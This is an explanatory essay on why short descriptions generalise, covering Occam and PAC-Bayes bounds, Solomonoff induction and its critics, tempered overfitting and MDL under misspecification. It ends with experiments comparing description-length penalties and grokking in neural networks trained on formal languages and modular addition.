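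They used the theorem to judge clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without seeing any labels. In one test, an algorithm sorted about 3,000 posts from newsgroups on atheism, baseball and space into three clusters. The message to Bob only has to name the topic of each cluster, which takes 4.8 bits. With half the posts as a test set, the bound on the error rate was 4.93 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, while always guessing the same topic would be wrong two-thirds of the time. But this was the best of ten runs from different random starting points. Telling Bob which run to use takes another 3.3 bits, which raised the bound to 5.46 per cent.

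Blum and Langford point out that several standard guarantees in learning theory all relate to the number of bits in this game, although their measures of complexity look quite different. Yang, Shi and colleagues have since derived a version for trained networks that uses the prequential regret instead of the string's length.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Unlike the results so far, which require independent random examples, Solomonoff's theorem covers sequences in which each symbol may depend on all the earlier ones, as the letters in a text do.

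An idealised predictor runs every possible program on a universal computer and keeps those whose output begins with the symbols seen so far. Each program has a weight of 2^−length, so a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is the total weight of the kept programs that print a 1 next, divided by the total weight of the kept programs that print any next symbol.

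Suppose a K-bit program generates a sequence of 0s and 1s exactly. A predictor gives each program of L bits a weight of 2^−L and guesses the next symbol favoured by the greater weight of programs. The total weight starts at no more than 1. Each wrong guess eliminates programs with at least half the remaining weight, but the true program always remains, so the total can't fall below 2^−K. The predictor therefore makes at most K wrong guesses, however long the sequence is. For the sequence that repeats 0001, a Python loop takes about 340 bits, so on a computer that runs Python directly the predictor makes at most about 340 wrong guesses, even over a billion symbols.

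The same argument is much weaker for a predictor that always follows the shortest program that fits. Each wrong guess rules out at least one program, but there may be nearly 2^K programs shorter than the true one, so the argument could allow nearly 2^K mistakes. Solomonoff's guarantee therefore applies to the mixture of programs. The Occam bound applies to the single shortest program, but only for independent examples.

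Most sources are partly random, and the general theorem covers them too. Let μ be the true probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each next symbol given all the earlier ones. For the coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, μ gives heads a probability of 0.7 on every flip. The theorem requires only that some program can compute μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that does. If M is Solomonoff's predictor, then for sequences of 0s and 1s

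Σ E[(M(next is 1) − μ(next is 1))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

up to a constant that does not depend on how long the sequence is. The sum runs over all steps, and E is the average over the sequences that μ might produce. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the bound for any number of symbols as K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. With two symbols their sum counts each error twice, which accounts for the factor of a half.

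The proof compares code lengths. The shortest program for μ has weight 2^−K(μ) in the mixture, so a message encoded with M is at most K(μ) bits longer than one encoded with μ, again up to a constant. This excess is the regret of a prequential code in which M is the learner. By a standard inequality, the expected number of extra bits at each step, multiplied by ln 2, is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities given by M and μ. Summing over the steps gives the theorem.

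If K(μ) is 100 bits, the squared errors add up to at most about 35, ignoring the constant. Over 10,000 symbols, that is an average of 0.0035 per symbol, or a typical gap of 0.06 between the predicted and true probabilities. Over a million symbols, the typical gap falls to 0.006.

The source may even change its behaviour, provided a program can compute the change, as in `x*x if x<101 else 0`. But the theorem limits the total error, not when the errors occur. A predictor that has seen the squares of 0 to 100 could be badly wrong at 101. That error would count towards the total, and the predictor would then learn from it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a right answer on the first unfamiliar case.

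Solomonoff's predictor is also impossible to build, since no computer can carry out the full calculation over all programs, as Schmidhuber notes in *The New AI*. It is useful as a standard for comparison. Schmidhuber also reports Hutter's later result that its number of errors is essentially bounded by that of any other predictor, including one that uses μ.

### Short codes for neural networks

These proofs hold whatever the bits describe. The Occam and PAC-MDL bounds need only a code that satisfies the Kraft inequality, and one example from Yang, Li and colleagues is a code that stores each of a network's parameters in a fixed number of bits. If Alice can specify a million weights in 100 bits, perhaps because they follow a regular pattern, the network has the same 0.72 per cent guarantee as a 100-bit formula.

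Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, goes further and argues that the proof does not depend on simplicity. The guarantee holds because there are few short strings, so a short description means that the learner has chosen from a small set. It would be just as good for a small set of enormous programs. Shalizi numbers all possible programs and keeps only a sparse selection, one for each prime number up to the number of examples. Most of the selected programs are extremely long. There are 1,229 primes below 10,000, so in the code that Alice and Bob agreed on, Alice can describe any of these programs in fewer than 11 bits, however long the program is. If the program fits 10,000 examples, its error rate is at most 0.10 per cent, a better guarantee than the 100-bit rule has.

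In Solomonoff's theorem, a program is anything a computer can run, including code that lists the weights of a neural network and then computes the network's output. The true distribution μ could be a neural network, and K(μ) would then be the length of the shortest program that reproduces its predictions. The theorem favours short programs, whether they contain rules or weights.

The PAC-Bayes bound extends the argument further, to weights that can take any value. Alice specifies a range of settings rather than exact weights, by adding random noise to the weights. The number of bits this takes depends only on how far the range departs from one that she and Bob agreed on beforehand. Langford works this out for linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and decide according to the sign. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the weights form a vector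 of length s, Alice needs about 0.72s² bits. A vector of length 10 takes about 72 bits, whether it has ten weights or a million.

The saving is real only if the classifier still classifies its training examples correctly with the noise added, and the guarantee applies to the noisy version. Langford reports that the method gives bounds that are useful in practice for support vector machines, a widely used type of classifier, and for neural networks. The figure of 32 million bits for a million-weight network therefore comes from one inefficient code, and researchers have used better codes to obtain meaningful bounds for some trained networks.

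## What the proofs leave open: language, noise and wrong models

The guarantees for short descriptions hold for any code that Alice and Bob fix before they see the data, but their choice of code can determine what a learner predicts. The guarantees also offer little protection when a learner fits every label, including the wrong ones, or when all its models misdescribe the source.

### Two languages, two rankings

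Suppose Alice has seen ten symbols, all 0, and wants the shortest program that reproduces them and predicts the next one. In her language, the program `0` prints 0 at every place, the program `1` prints 1 at every place, and `i` is the number of places already filled. Bob's language has different basic symbols. In it, `g` prints 0 at the first ten places and 1 after that, and `r` prints 1 at the first ten places and 0 after that.

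| Sequence | Alice's program | Bits | Bob's program | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for ever | `0` | 8 | `g if i<10 else r` | 128 |
| Ten 0s, then 1 for ever | `0 if i<10 else 1` | 128 | `g` | 8 |

Both sequences fit the ten symbols, but Alice's shortest program predicts another 0 and Bob's predicts a 1. Alice finds Bob's symbols contrived, and he finds hers just as contrived, because in his language `0` is `g` with a switch in the middle.

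*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses a similar pair of sequences to argue against Solomonoff's predictor, which weights programs by their length. If only these two programs competed, Alice's version of the predictor would favour 0 by 2^120 to 1, and Bob's would favour 1 by the same odds. The puzzle goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked in 1955 why people who have seen only green emeralds expect the next one to be green and not "grue", his word for things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise.

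The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two universal programming languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A. The proof takes one step. Anyone can turn a program in B into a program in A by putting an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever x is, so c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

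This reassurance depends on the amount of data. Suppose the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. In the Occam bound it adds 100,000 × ln 2 / m to the limit on the error rate, where m is the number of emails. With 100 million emails that is 0.07 percentage points. With 10,000 it is 693 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that it matters whether the languages or the sequence are chosen first. If Alice and Bob fix two languages and then watch a sequence grow, the two complexities per symbol converge. But if they already have the sequence, they can find two languages whose complexities for it differ by any amount.

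The language matters most when examples are few, which is also where Chollet sees the greatest advantage for program synthesis. A search that learns from two examples depends heavily on which building blocks its designer chose. Parametric models depend on similar choices, because a network's design makes some functions easy to express and others hard, and the number of bits needed to describe a trained network depends on the code for its parameters.

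### Whether the theory justifies Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler explanations. In 1999, Pedro Domingos distinguished two versions of it for data-mining researchers. The first is to choose the simpler of two models that predict new data equally well, because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is to choose the simpler of two models that fit the training data equally well, because it will probably predict better. Domingos accepted the first version but rejected the second, and the argument for short programs depends on the second.

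Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's theorem does not prove the rejected version, because the theorem does not depend on giving short programs more weight. Suppose a predictor mixes many hypotheses and gives one of them an initial weight of w. It needs at most −log₂ w more bits to encode any data than that hypothesis would. The proof requires only that w is greater than zero. Alice could give a 30-bit program more weight than a 20-bit one, and her predictor would still converge on the right probabilities for every computable source. The weights must add up to no more than 1, so she cannot favour all the long programs, but she can choose which ones to favour. Sterkenburg thinks the predictor succeeds because it includes every computable hypothesis, and he finds it unclear what simplicity adds.

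Defenders of Solomonoff's approach answer the language problem by pointing out that, with probability 1, predictors based on different languages come to agree as data accumulate. They answer the objection that the predictor can't be computed by proposing a computable approximation, for example one that stops searching for programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that they cannot consistently give both answers.

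The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every predictor a computer can run fails to learn some sequence that a program can produce. For any such predictor, we can write a program that runs it, looks at the probability it gives to each possible next symbol, and prints one with a probability of ½ or less. The predictor therefore needs at least one bit for every symbol and never compresses the sequence, however long the sequence is, although the program that produces it is only slightly longer than the predictor. For instance, a predictor that always gives each symbol a probability of ½ never learns a sequence of only 0s.

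Every computable approximation has such blind spots, and two approximations can have different ones. They are therefore not guaranteed ever to agree, and seeing the same evidence may even move them towards complete disagreement. Neth proves that this can happen but does not estimate how often. Every practical program search is an approximation of this kind, so its users cannot count on more data to remove the effect of their choice of language.

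A weaker justification of the razor still holds. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, considers a learner that uses a very rich set of rules, such as all polynomial curves that could separate spam from other email. However the training emails are labelled, some curve in this set fits them perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the curve will classify new email correctly. Minimising training errors alone therefore gives no guarantee about new email. The learner can get one by dividing the curves into classes by degree and penalising each class according to its capacity, which is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way.

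Capacity has an advantage over description length, because it doesn't depend on how Alice writes the rules down. It also differs from the number of parameters. Sterkenburg's example is the family of sine curves that vary only in frequency, which has one parameter but unlimited capacity. The guarantee holds even when the best curve has a high degree, although it is then weaker. Preferring simple classes is therefore a good strategy whether or not the truth is simple, and Grünwald takes the same view of MDL.

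But this argument is a reason to prefer small classes of rules to large ones, and it doesn't tell us which of two individual programs to prefer. Alice also has to choose the classes herself. Putting `0` in the smallest class would give her one guarantee, and putting `g` there would give her another that is just as valid.

### Are all learners equal on average?

Another objection is that no learning method is better than any other. Suppose Alice knows the labels of ten emails out of twelve. There are four ways to label the other two, and if all four are equally likely, any method of guessing gets one of the two right on average. David Wolpert generalised this in 1996, proving that every learner is right on half of the examples it has not seen, averaged over all possible ways of labeling the data. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems. If all labelings were equally likely, a preference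 for short programs would do no better than a preference for long ones.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the average is over the wrong problems. Nearly all possible labelings are random noise. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of them can be compressed by k bits or more, so fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. The labels of real datasets compress far more than that. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to encode the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a range of tabular datasets. In most cases the encoded labels took far fewer bits than a plain list, even counting the network's parameters and the decoding program.

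They conclude that a single learner with a general preference for low complexity can do well on many real problems, and that neural networks have this preference. In one test they reshaped tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still compressed the labels well enough to yield useful limits on their error rates.

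*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) replies differently. The theorems assume that a learning method receives only data, but many standard methods also need a model from the user, which contains the user's assumptions. We can only expect such a method to do as well as possible relative to the model it was given.

The evidence on compression is a good answer to the claim that all learners are equal. It does not settle the disagreement between Alice and Bob, because both of their sequences are highly compressible in both languages, with a million symbols of either taking at most 128 bits. Nor does it favour symbolic models, since the learners Goldblum and colleagues tested were neural networks.

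*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports a related preference. The more a standard compression algorithm can shorten a function's description, the more often networks with randomly chosen parameters compute that function. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but objects to treating it as an approximation to a universal standard of simplicity. It is one particular preference, and researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits.

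### Fitting every noisy label

Now suppose that a random tenth of Alice's 10,000 emails are mislabelled. The best possible rule takes 100 bits and mispredicts 10 per cent of the labels, on old and new emails alike. What happens if Alice instead chooses the shortest program that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones?

One such program is the good rule with a list of the 1,000 exceptions attached. It would predict well, since new emails would hardly ever be on the list. But to tell 10,000 random emails apart, the list needs about 27 bits for each exception, or 27,000 bits in all. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, found a much shorter program. Imagine a numbered collection of functions, each of which reverses the good rule's verdict on a random tenth of all possible emails. A given function reverses exactly the right ones among the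 10,000 with probability 2^(−10,000 × H(0.1)), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the average number of bits per flip for a coin that lands heads with probability p. H(0.1) is 0.469, so Alice should find a suitable function among the first 2^4,690 or so. Its number takes about 4,690 bits.

This program also reverses a random tenth of the verdicts on new emails. It is wrong when the good rule is wrong and the function doesn't reverse the verdict, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent of the time, and when the good rule is right and the function reverses it, which happens another 9 per cent of the time. Manoj and Srebro proved that the shortest perfect program behaves like this. With random noise at a rate of ε, its error rate tends to 2ε(1 − ε), which is 18 per cent here. If the noise is not random, the error rate tends to at most 1 − 2^(−H(ε)), or 28 per cent.

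Learning theorists call this tempered overfitting. The learner does worse than the best rule but better than a coin flip, however much data it gets. The program is a theoretical construction. Alice would need so much computation to find or run it that no practical program search would return it.

The example also shows a weakness in comparing total message lengths. Alice could instead use an ordinary two-part code, sending the 100-bit rule followed by corrections to the labels. Bob has the training emails, so the corrections take about 4,690 bits and the whole message about 4,800, nearly the same length as the perfect program. Yet the rule has an error rate of 10 per cent on new emails, compared with 18 per cent for the perfect program, because the corrections apply only to the training emails and do not change the rule's other predictions.

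The objection applies to any learner that must fit its data perfectly. Large neural networks often fit their data perfectly, and *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves a similar result for the smallest networks that fit noisy labels. A program search that accepts only exact matches has the same weakness on noisy measurements, but not on puzzles or arithmetic, where every example is correct. Learners that may leave some labels unexplained mostly avoid this problem. As Zhu and Srebro note, the ordinary two-part code eventually settles on the best rule if the noise is random, although there is no general guarantee of how soon.

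### One good classifier and endless bad ones

The two-part code can still fail if its assumptions about the mistakes are wrong. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem in which it keeps failing however much data it gets. Suppose each email carries an endless list of yes-or-no marks, and classifier k reports mark k. Classifier 0 is good and is wrong on a random 20 per cent of emails. All the others are bad and are wrong on 35 per cent. Every bad classifier is right on the same 30 per cent of emails, the easy ones. On the rest, each is right or wrong by a separate coin flip.

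In a sample of 10,000 emails, about 7,000 are hard. A given bad classifier has a 2^−7,000 chance of getting all the hard ones right, but the list of classifiers is infinite, so one of roughly the first 2^7,000 gets the whole sample right.

| Choice | Bits for the classifier | Bits for its mistakes | Total | Error on new emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good classifier | a few | 7,219 | about 7,220 | 20% |
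| Lucky bad classifier | about 7,000 | 0 | about 7,000 | 35% |

MDL selects the bad classifier that fits the data by luck. With a million emails, the total description length is about 722,000 bits for the best classifier and 700,000 for a bad one, so MDL selects a bad one again, and it keeps doing so no matter how much data it gets. Grünwald and Langford show that in this construction the chosen classifier's error rate can be close to 16 percentage points higher than the best one's.

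A Bayesian learner, which takes a vote of all the classifiers weighted by their prior and their fit to the data, does no better on this problem. But its long-run average error rate is at most H(ε), where ε is the error rate of the best classifier. If the best classifier has an error rate of 10 per cent, this limit is 47 per cent.

The trouble comes from the code for the mistakes, which assumes that a classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every email. That is false even for the good classifier. If all the other marks agree, the email is easy and they give its correct label, so anyone who looks at them can tell when mark 0 is wrong. No classifier with a constant error rate describes the source, so statisticians would call this set of models misspecified. Solomonoff's predictor avoids the problem for any computable source, because the true distribution is always among its hypotheses, but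 the predictor itself cannot be computed. In practice, both symbolic and parametric learners can have the same problem, because a symbolic language may lack an operation that the data require and a network may be trained with the wrong noise model.

The Occam bound still holds here, and a learner that minimises it would choose the good classifier. With a 5 per cent chance of failure, the simple square-root version limits the lucky classifier's error rate to 49 per cent, because naming that classifier takes 7,000 bits. If naming the good classifier takes 10 bits, its limit is 22 per cent. Grünwald and Langford proved that minimising a bound of this type leads to the best classifier in the long run. Unlike the two-part code, such a bound does not let a bit added to the model cancel a bit saved on the data.

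### Giving the model's bits more weight

This suggests changing the exchange rate. Zhu and Srebro studied learners that minimise

λ × L(model) + L(data given model),

where λ = 1 is the ordinary two-part code. At λ = 2, each bit of the model counts double, which ranks models in the same way as halving the weight of the data.

They worked out exactly how bad the result can be in the long run, using a simpler crowd of bad classifiers. Suppose that each one is wrong on any email with probability q, independently of the others. One with a perfect record on m emails then takes about −m log₂(1 − q) bits to name, and the good classifier's mistakes take m × H(ε) bits. The learner prefers the perfect record whenever −λ log₂(1 − q) is less than H(ε). The worst error rate it can be led to is therefore

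1 − 2^(−H(ε)/λ).

Zhu and Srebro proved that no code and no source can do worse than this when λ is at most 1. Above 1, the classifier that wins makes a few training mistakes, and the formula is longer. Their results give these limits on the error rate with unlimited data:

| Weight on the model's bits | Best rule wrong on 1% | Best rule wrong on 10% | Best rule wrong on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = ½ | 10.6% | 48% | 63% |
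| λ = 1 | 5.4% | 28% | 39% |
| λ = 2 | 2.8% | 17% | 27% |
| λ = 10 | 1.3% | 11% | 21% |

The ordinary two-part code always does better than a coin flip, but the ratio of its error rate to the best achievable one can be largest when the data are nearly clean. At 1 per cent noise, that ratio can be more than five. Below λ = 1, the learner can do worse than a coin flip, and its worst-case error rate approaches 100 per cent as λ approaches 0.

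The gap closes completely only if λ grows with the number of examples, m, but more slowly than m / log m. The best choice in Zhu and Srebro's bound is about √(m / (L + log₂ m)), where L is the length of the best rule. For a 100-bit rule and 10,000 emails, that is roughly 9. If λ grows to more than ten times m, the learner may keep a short, bad rule regardless of the data.

Zhu and Srebro proved this for models that can be listed one by one, as programs can, and expect a similar result for models with continuous parameters. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (2026) proves the same limits for PAC-Bayes learners, which use a weighted set of models instead of a single one.

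Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen had earlier proposed a similar repair for Bayesian learning under a wrong model. They raise the probability each model assigns to the data to a power below 1, which gives the data term less weight, and they use the data to choose the power. A power of ½ corresponds to λ = 2.

The repair slows learning when the model is right, because the learner adopts a useful detail only if it saves at least λ times as many bits as it takes to state. Suppose Alice flips a coin 100 times and gets 70 heads. Stating the bias takes 3.3 bits and saves 11.9, so she would adopt the biased coin at λ = 1 or 2. At λ = 4 she would keep treating it as fair until she had more flips.

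All these limits are for the worst possible code, and a particular code can do much better. Choosing the shortest program that fits the data perfectly corresponds to λ approaching 0, where the worst-case error rate is 100 per cent. Manoj and Srebro studied this choice for programs in a universal language. Their limit is 28 per cent when the best rule is wrong on 10 per cent, the same as the worst case for the ordinary two-part code. The limit is lower because a universal language can describe any pattern of noise in about as many bits as the corrections would take, so a perfect fit never requires a program much longer than the best rule plus its corrections.

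## Experiments on learning exact rules

The proofs bound how badly a short description can predict, but they don't show whether ordinary training finds one. Researchers often test this on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. The rule fixes how likely each string is, so an experimenter knows the best possible score and can sometimes write down a network that achieves it.

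The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, a run of a's followed by equally many b's, such as ab or aaabbb. Suppose each string starts with one a, and each a is followed by another with probability 0.7. Encoding whether another a follows takes 0.88 bits on average. This choice occurs 3.3 times in an average string, so the best code takes 2.94 bits per string. After the first b, anyone who has counted the a's can predict the rest of the string with certainty. A network that counts is right on strings of any length, while one that has only learned what short strings look like eventually goes wrong as strings get longer.

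Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, set the weights of a small recurrent network by hand so that it counts. It handled every string correctly up to n = 1,500. They also trained the same design by gradient descent on strings with at most 21 a's, and checked progress on strings from n = 22 to 71. The best trained network made its first mistake at n = 73.

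Since the design can represent the rule, the fault lies in training, and Lan and colleagues attribute it to the objective. They compared the hand-set network with others close to it and found that it was not an optimum of the standard training loss, with or without the usual penalties on large weights. It was an optimum when they replaced those penalties with the number of bits needed to write the network down.

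### The bits in a weight

The usual penalties are L1, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and L2, which adds up their squares. Under both, a smaller weight counts as simpler. Lan and colleagues instead write each weight as a fraction and count the bits in its code. The code for 2/5 is 1 for the plus sign, 11010 for the 2 and 1110101 for the 5, or 13 bits in all. The code for each whole number has a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves, so the receiver knows where the number ends.

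In this code a weight of 1 takes 7 bits and a weight of 1/10 takes 13. A weight of 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000 as a fraction, takes 57 bits. L1 and L2 penalties would instead be largest for 1 and smallest for 0.02234.

A small weight can in principle hold any amount of information. Abudy (2025), in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, imagines encoding *War and Peace* as a string of 0s and 1s and storing it in the digits after the point of a single weight. L1 and L2 would hardly penalise this weight because it is less than 1, and the network could still be very sparse, with nearly all its other weights at zero. Real weights have limited precision, but a large network could spread the book over many of them. Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent would probably never find such a weight. In practice, they worry about a milder version,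 in which a network tunes its weights to accidents in the sample.

The fraction code goes back to *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021), which used an evolutionary search to build recurrent networks that minimise description length. The search could change the wiring as well as the weights. It found networks that are correct for strings of any length in aⁿbⁿ and in Dyck-1, the language of well-matched brackets. It failed on Dyck-2, which has two kinds of bracket, so a network must remember which kind opened last.

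### Six languages and four penalties

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) compared penalties more systematically in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They used six languages: aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Dyck-1, Dyck-2, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a toy English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". Each language had a "golden" network, whose predicted probabilities match the true ones. They put a copy of it into a population of random networks and let a genetic algorithm mutate and select them, using MDL, L1, L2 or no penalty. In the runs without a penalty, they capped the networks at three times the golden network's length.

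The search could add and remove units and connections. The last four columns of the table give the winning network's loss on test strings, as a percentage above the best possible loss.

| Language | Golden network (bits) | MDL's network (bits) | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
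| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

MDL came closest to the optimum in every language. The other searches mostly overfitted, ending with networks that fitted the training strings better than the true probabilities do. Toy English shows that a network with small weights isn't necessarily simple. Abudy's thesis reports that the absolute values of the weights add up to 15 in the L1 network and 49 in the golden network, but the L1 network takes 1,215 bits to write down and the golden one 870.

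In a second experiment the search could change only the weights, and MDL stayed within 0.8 per cent of the optimum on every language. The choice of penalty made almost no difference on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, where the other methods also stayed within 0.2 per cent. Some gaps widened on the last three languages in the table. With L2, the gap on toy English rose from 21.0 to 39.3 per cent, and with no penalty the gap on nested sums rose from 7.0 to 21.3 per cent.

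### Shorter but slightly wrong

In the architecture search on Dyck-2, MDL replaced the perfect network with one that is 252 bits shorter, which contradicts Abudy and colleagues' claim that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations. The replacement needs 9 more bits to encode the 500 training strings, so its total description length is 243 bits lower. This makes it the better model by the MDL criterion, although it is 2 per cent worse on the test strings.

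In the weights-only experiment, MDL found a 490-bit network for Dyck-2 that matches the optimum to the last digit reported. The wrong network is 163 bits shorter but needs about 9 more bits to encode every 500 strings. At this rate, the exact network would have the lower total description length after roughly 9,000 strings, so MDL would choose it given more data.

On toy English, MDL's 414-bit network encoded the training sentences in slightly fewer bits than the golden network did, so the training data did not reveal its error. The network gives zero probability to a word that can in fact come next, so a sentence containing that word would take infinitely many bits to send. To get a finite score, the researchers replaced zero with 10⁻¹⁰, which counts as 33 bits. The winning networks under all four methods made this kind of error, so the percentages in the toy English row depend on an arbitrary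 number, and their order means more than their size.

The negative figure for nested sums is also a sign of error. The test covers only formulas of up to 40 symbols. No network can beat the true probabilities over the whole language, so a network that beats them on short formulas must do worse on longer ones.

The tests are less demanding than the one Lan and colleagues used. They weight each string by its probability, so aⁿbⁿ strings with more than 30 a's together get about two parts in 100,000 of the total weight. For the bracket languages, the test strings have at most 10 symbols, although training strings could have up to 200. A low test loss therefore means that a network has the right probabilities for common strings, but it is weak evidence that the network keeps counting when strings get very long.

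The design also favours MDL in some ways. Starting from the golden network tests whether an objective keeps a perfect network, which is easier than finding one. The golden network for Dyck-1 came from an earlier search under MDL, and those for aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ came from the 2021 work, so these networks had already scored well under MDL. MDL may also simply have penalised the networks more heavily. Abudy and colleagues list only one strength for L1 and L2, λ = 1, in the gradient descent runs. If they also used it in the genetic search, the penalty on the golden toy English network was 49 under L1 and 870 under MDL, while the data took about 2,230 bits. Trying several strengths for L1 and L2 would show how much of the gap is due to the size of the penalty.

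The networks are tiny, and the search takes a lot of computation. Each run evolved 500 populations of 500 networks on 252 processor cores for up to two days. The experiments used a single random seed.

### Gradient descent from the right answer

Gradient descent needs an objective that changes smoothly with the weights, but the bit count jumps. Moving a weight from 1 to 1.001 raises its length from 7 bits to 43. Abudy and colleagues therefore left MDL out of their third experiment, which started gradient descent at golden networks for three languages and trained with L1, L2 or no penalty.

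Every run drifted away from the perfect solution, though not far. For Dyck-1, the gap to the optimum went from 0.8 per cent to 1.0 with no penalty, 4.4 with L2 and 5.0 with L1. For aⁿbⁿ, no run ended more than 0.5 per cent above the optimum. The weights of the aⁿbⁿ network went from 274 bits to more than 5,500, mostly because of how they are encoded, since almost any small adjustment turns a simple fraction into a long one. With L1 and L2, the loss on the training strings generally rose as well, so those networks were not overfitting. The penalty was shrinking their large weights at the expense of accuracy, and a weaker penalty might have done less harm.

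The experiment shows that standard objectives do not keep a network at the exact rule. This leaves open whether gradient descent would find the rule if the objective favoured it. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) built a smooth version of description length for Transformers. It describes each weight by a range of values instead of a single number, and weights take fewer bits to encode if they cluster around a few shared values. They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

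| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. The new objective favours the exact solution by a factor of about 3,000, yet training from random weights did not come close to it. Both explanations for gradient descent's failure are therefore partly right. The standard objective does not favour the exact rule, and gradient descent can get stuck even with an objective that does. Shaw and colleagues saw the same failure in a much smaller network that only had to copy its input, where the shared values collapsed into a single cluster.

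Giving a network good initial weights does not solve the problem either. McCoy and Griffiths first trained a recurrent network on 25,000 formal languages, drawn from a distribution that favours short definitions. They reported that it then learned new languages about as well as a symbolic program learner by Yang and Piantadosi. But in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, a follow-up from the same group as the MDL experiments, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) found that this depended on stopping training early. When they trained for longer, the loss on new strings rose as the training loss fell.

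The original comparison also scored only the 25 most frequent strings in each language, and Well and colleagues tested longer ones. After training on 100,000 strings of aⁿbⁿ, the longest of which had 37 a's, the network ended strings at the right place only up to n = 45. The program learner found the exact rule after 1,000 strings. Symbolic search directly outperformed gradient descent here, but the program learner's building blocks were designed for formal languages.

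### Rules that gradient descent does find

In other experiments, gradient descent finds a rule without a description-length penalty. The best known concern modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 23, for example, 20 + 5 gives 2. Researchers train a network on part of the addition table and test it on the rest. At first it memorises, scoring perfectly on the training pairs and badly on the others. Much later, without any new data, its accuracy on the held-out pairs jumps. Power and colleagues, who reported this in 2022, called it grokking. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), they found weight decay essential. Weight decay, a standard technique closely related to L2, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

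Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a network had learned. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and full turns drop out by themselves. The network gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With p = 23 and k = 1, the answers next to the right one score 0.96, which is dangerously close. Using several values of k at once widens the gap. With k = 1 and k = 5 together, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong one 1.17. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the result as a majority vote among the different values of k, in which weight decay gradually removes the ones that contribute only noise.

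One explanation of grokking, from Varma and colleagues, resembles the two-part code but uses the size of the weights in place of bits. As *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) summarises it, beyond a certain amount of data a circuit that computes the rule is more efficient than one that memorises. A memorised table grows with each new example, while a rule stays the same size. Listing the answers to 368 sums modulo 23 takes 1,665 bits, and the program `(a+b)%23` takes 64.

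Grokking depends on the training settings and the learning rule. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, each with 368 of the 529 pairs as training data and a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. One run that grokked reached 90 per cent accuracy on the held-out pairs after 8,300 updates. A run with about a quarter of its weight decay and a lower learning rate only memorised the training pairs. Another, with ten times the decay, learned the training pairs and then lost them. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), several learning rules that replace the exact gradient with a rougher signal fitted the training pairs, but their accuracy on the rest stayed near zero for 15,000 passes through the data.

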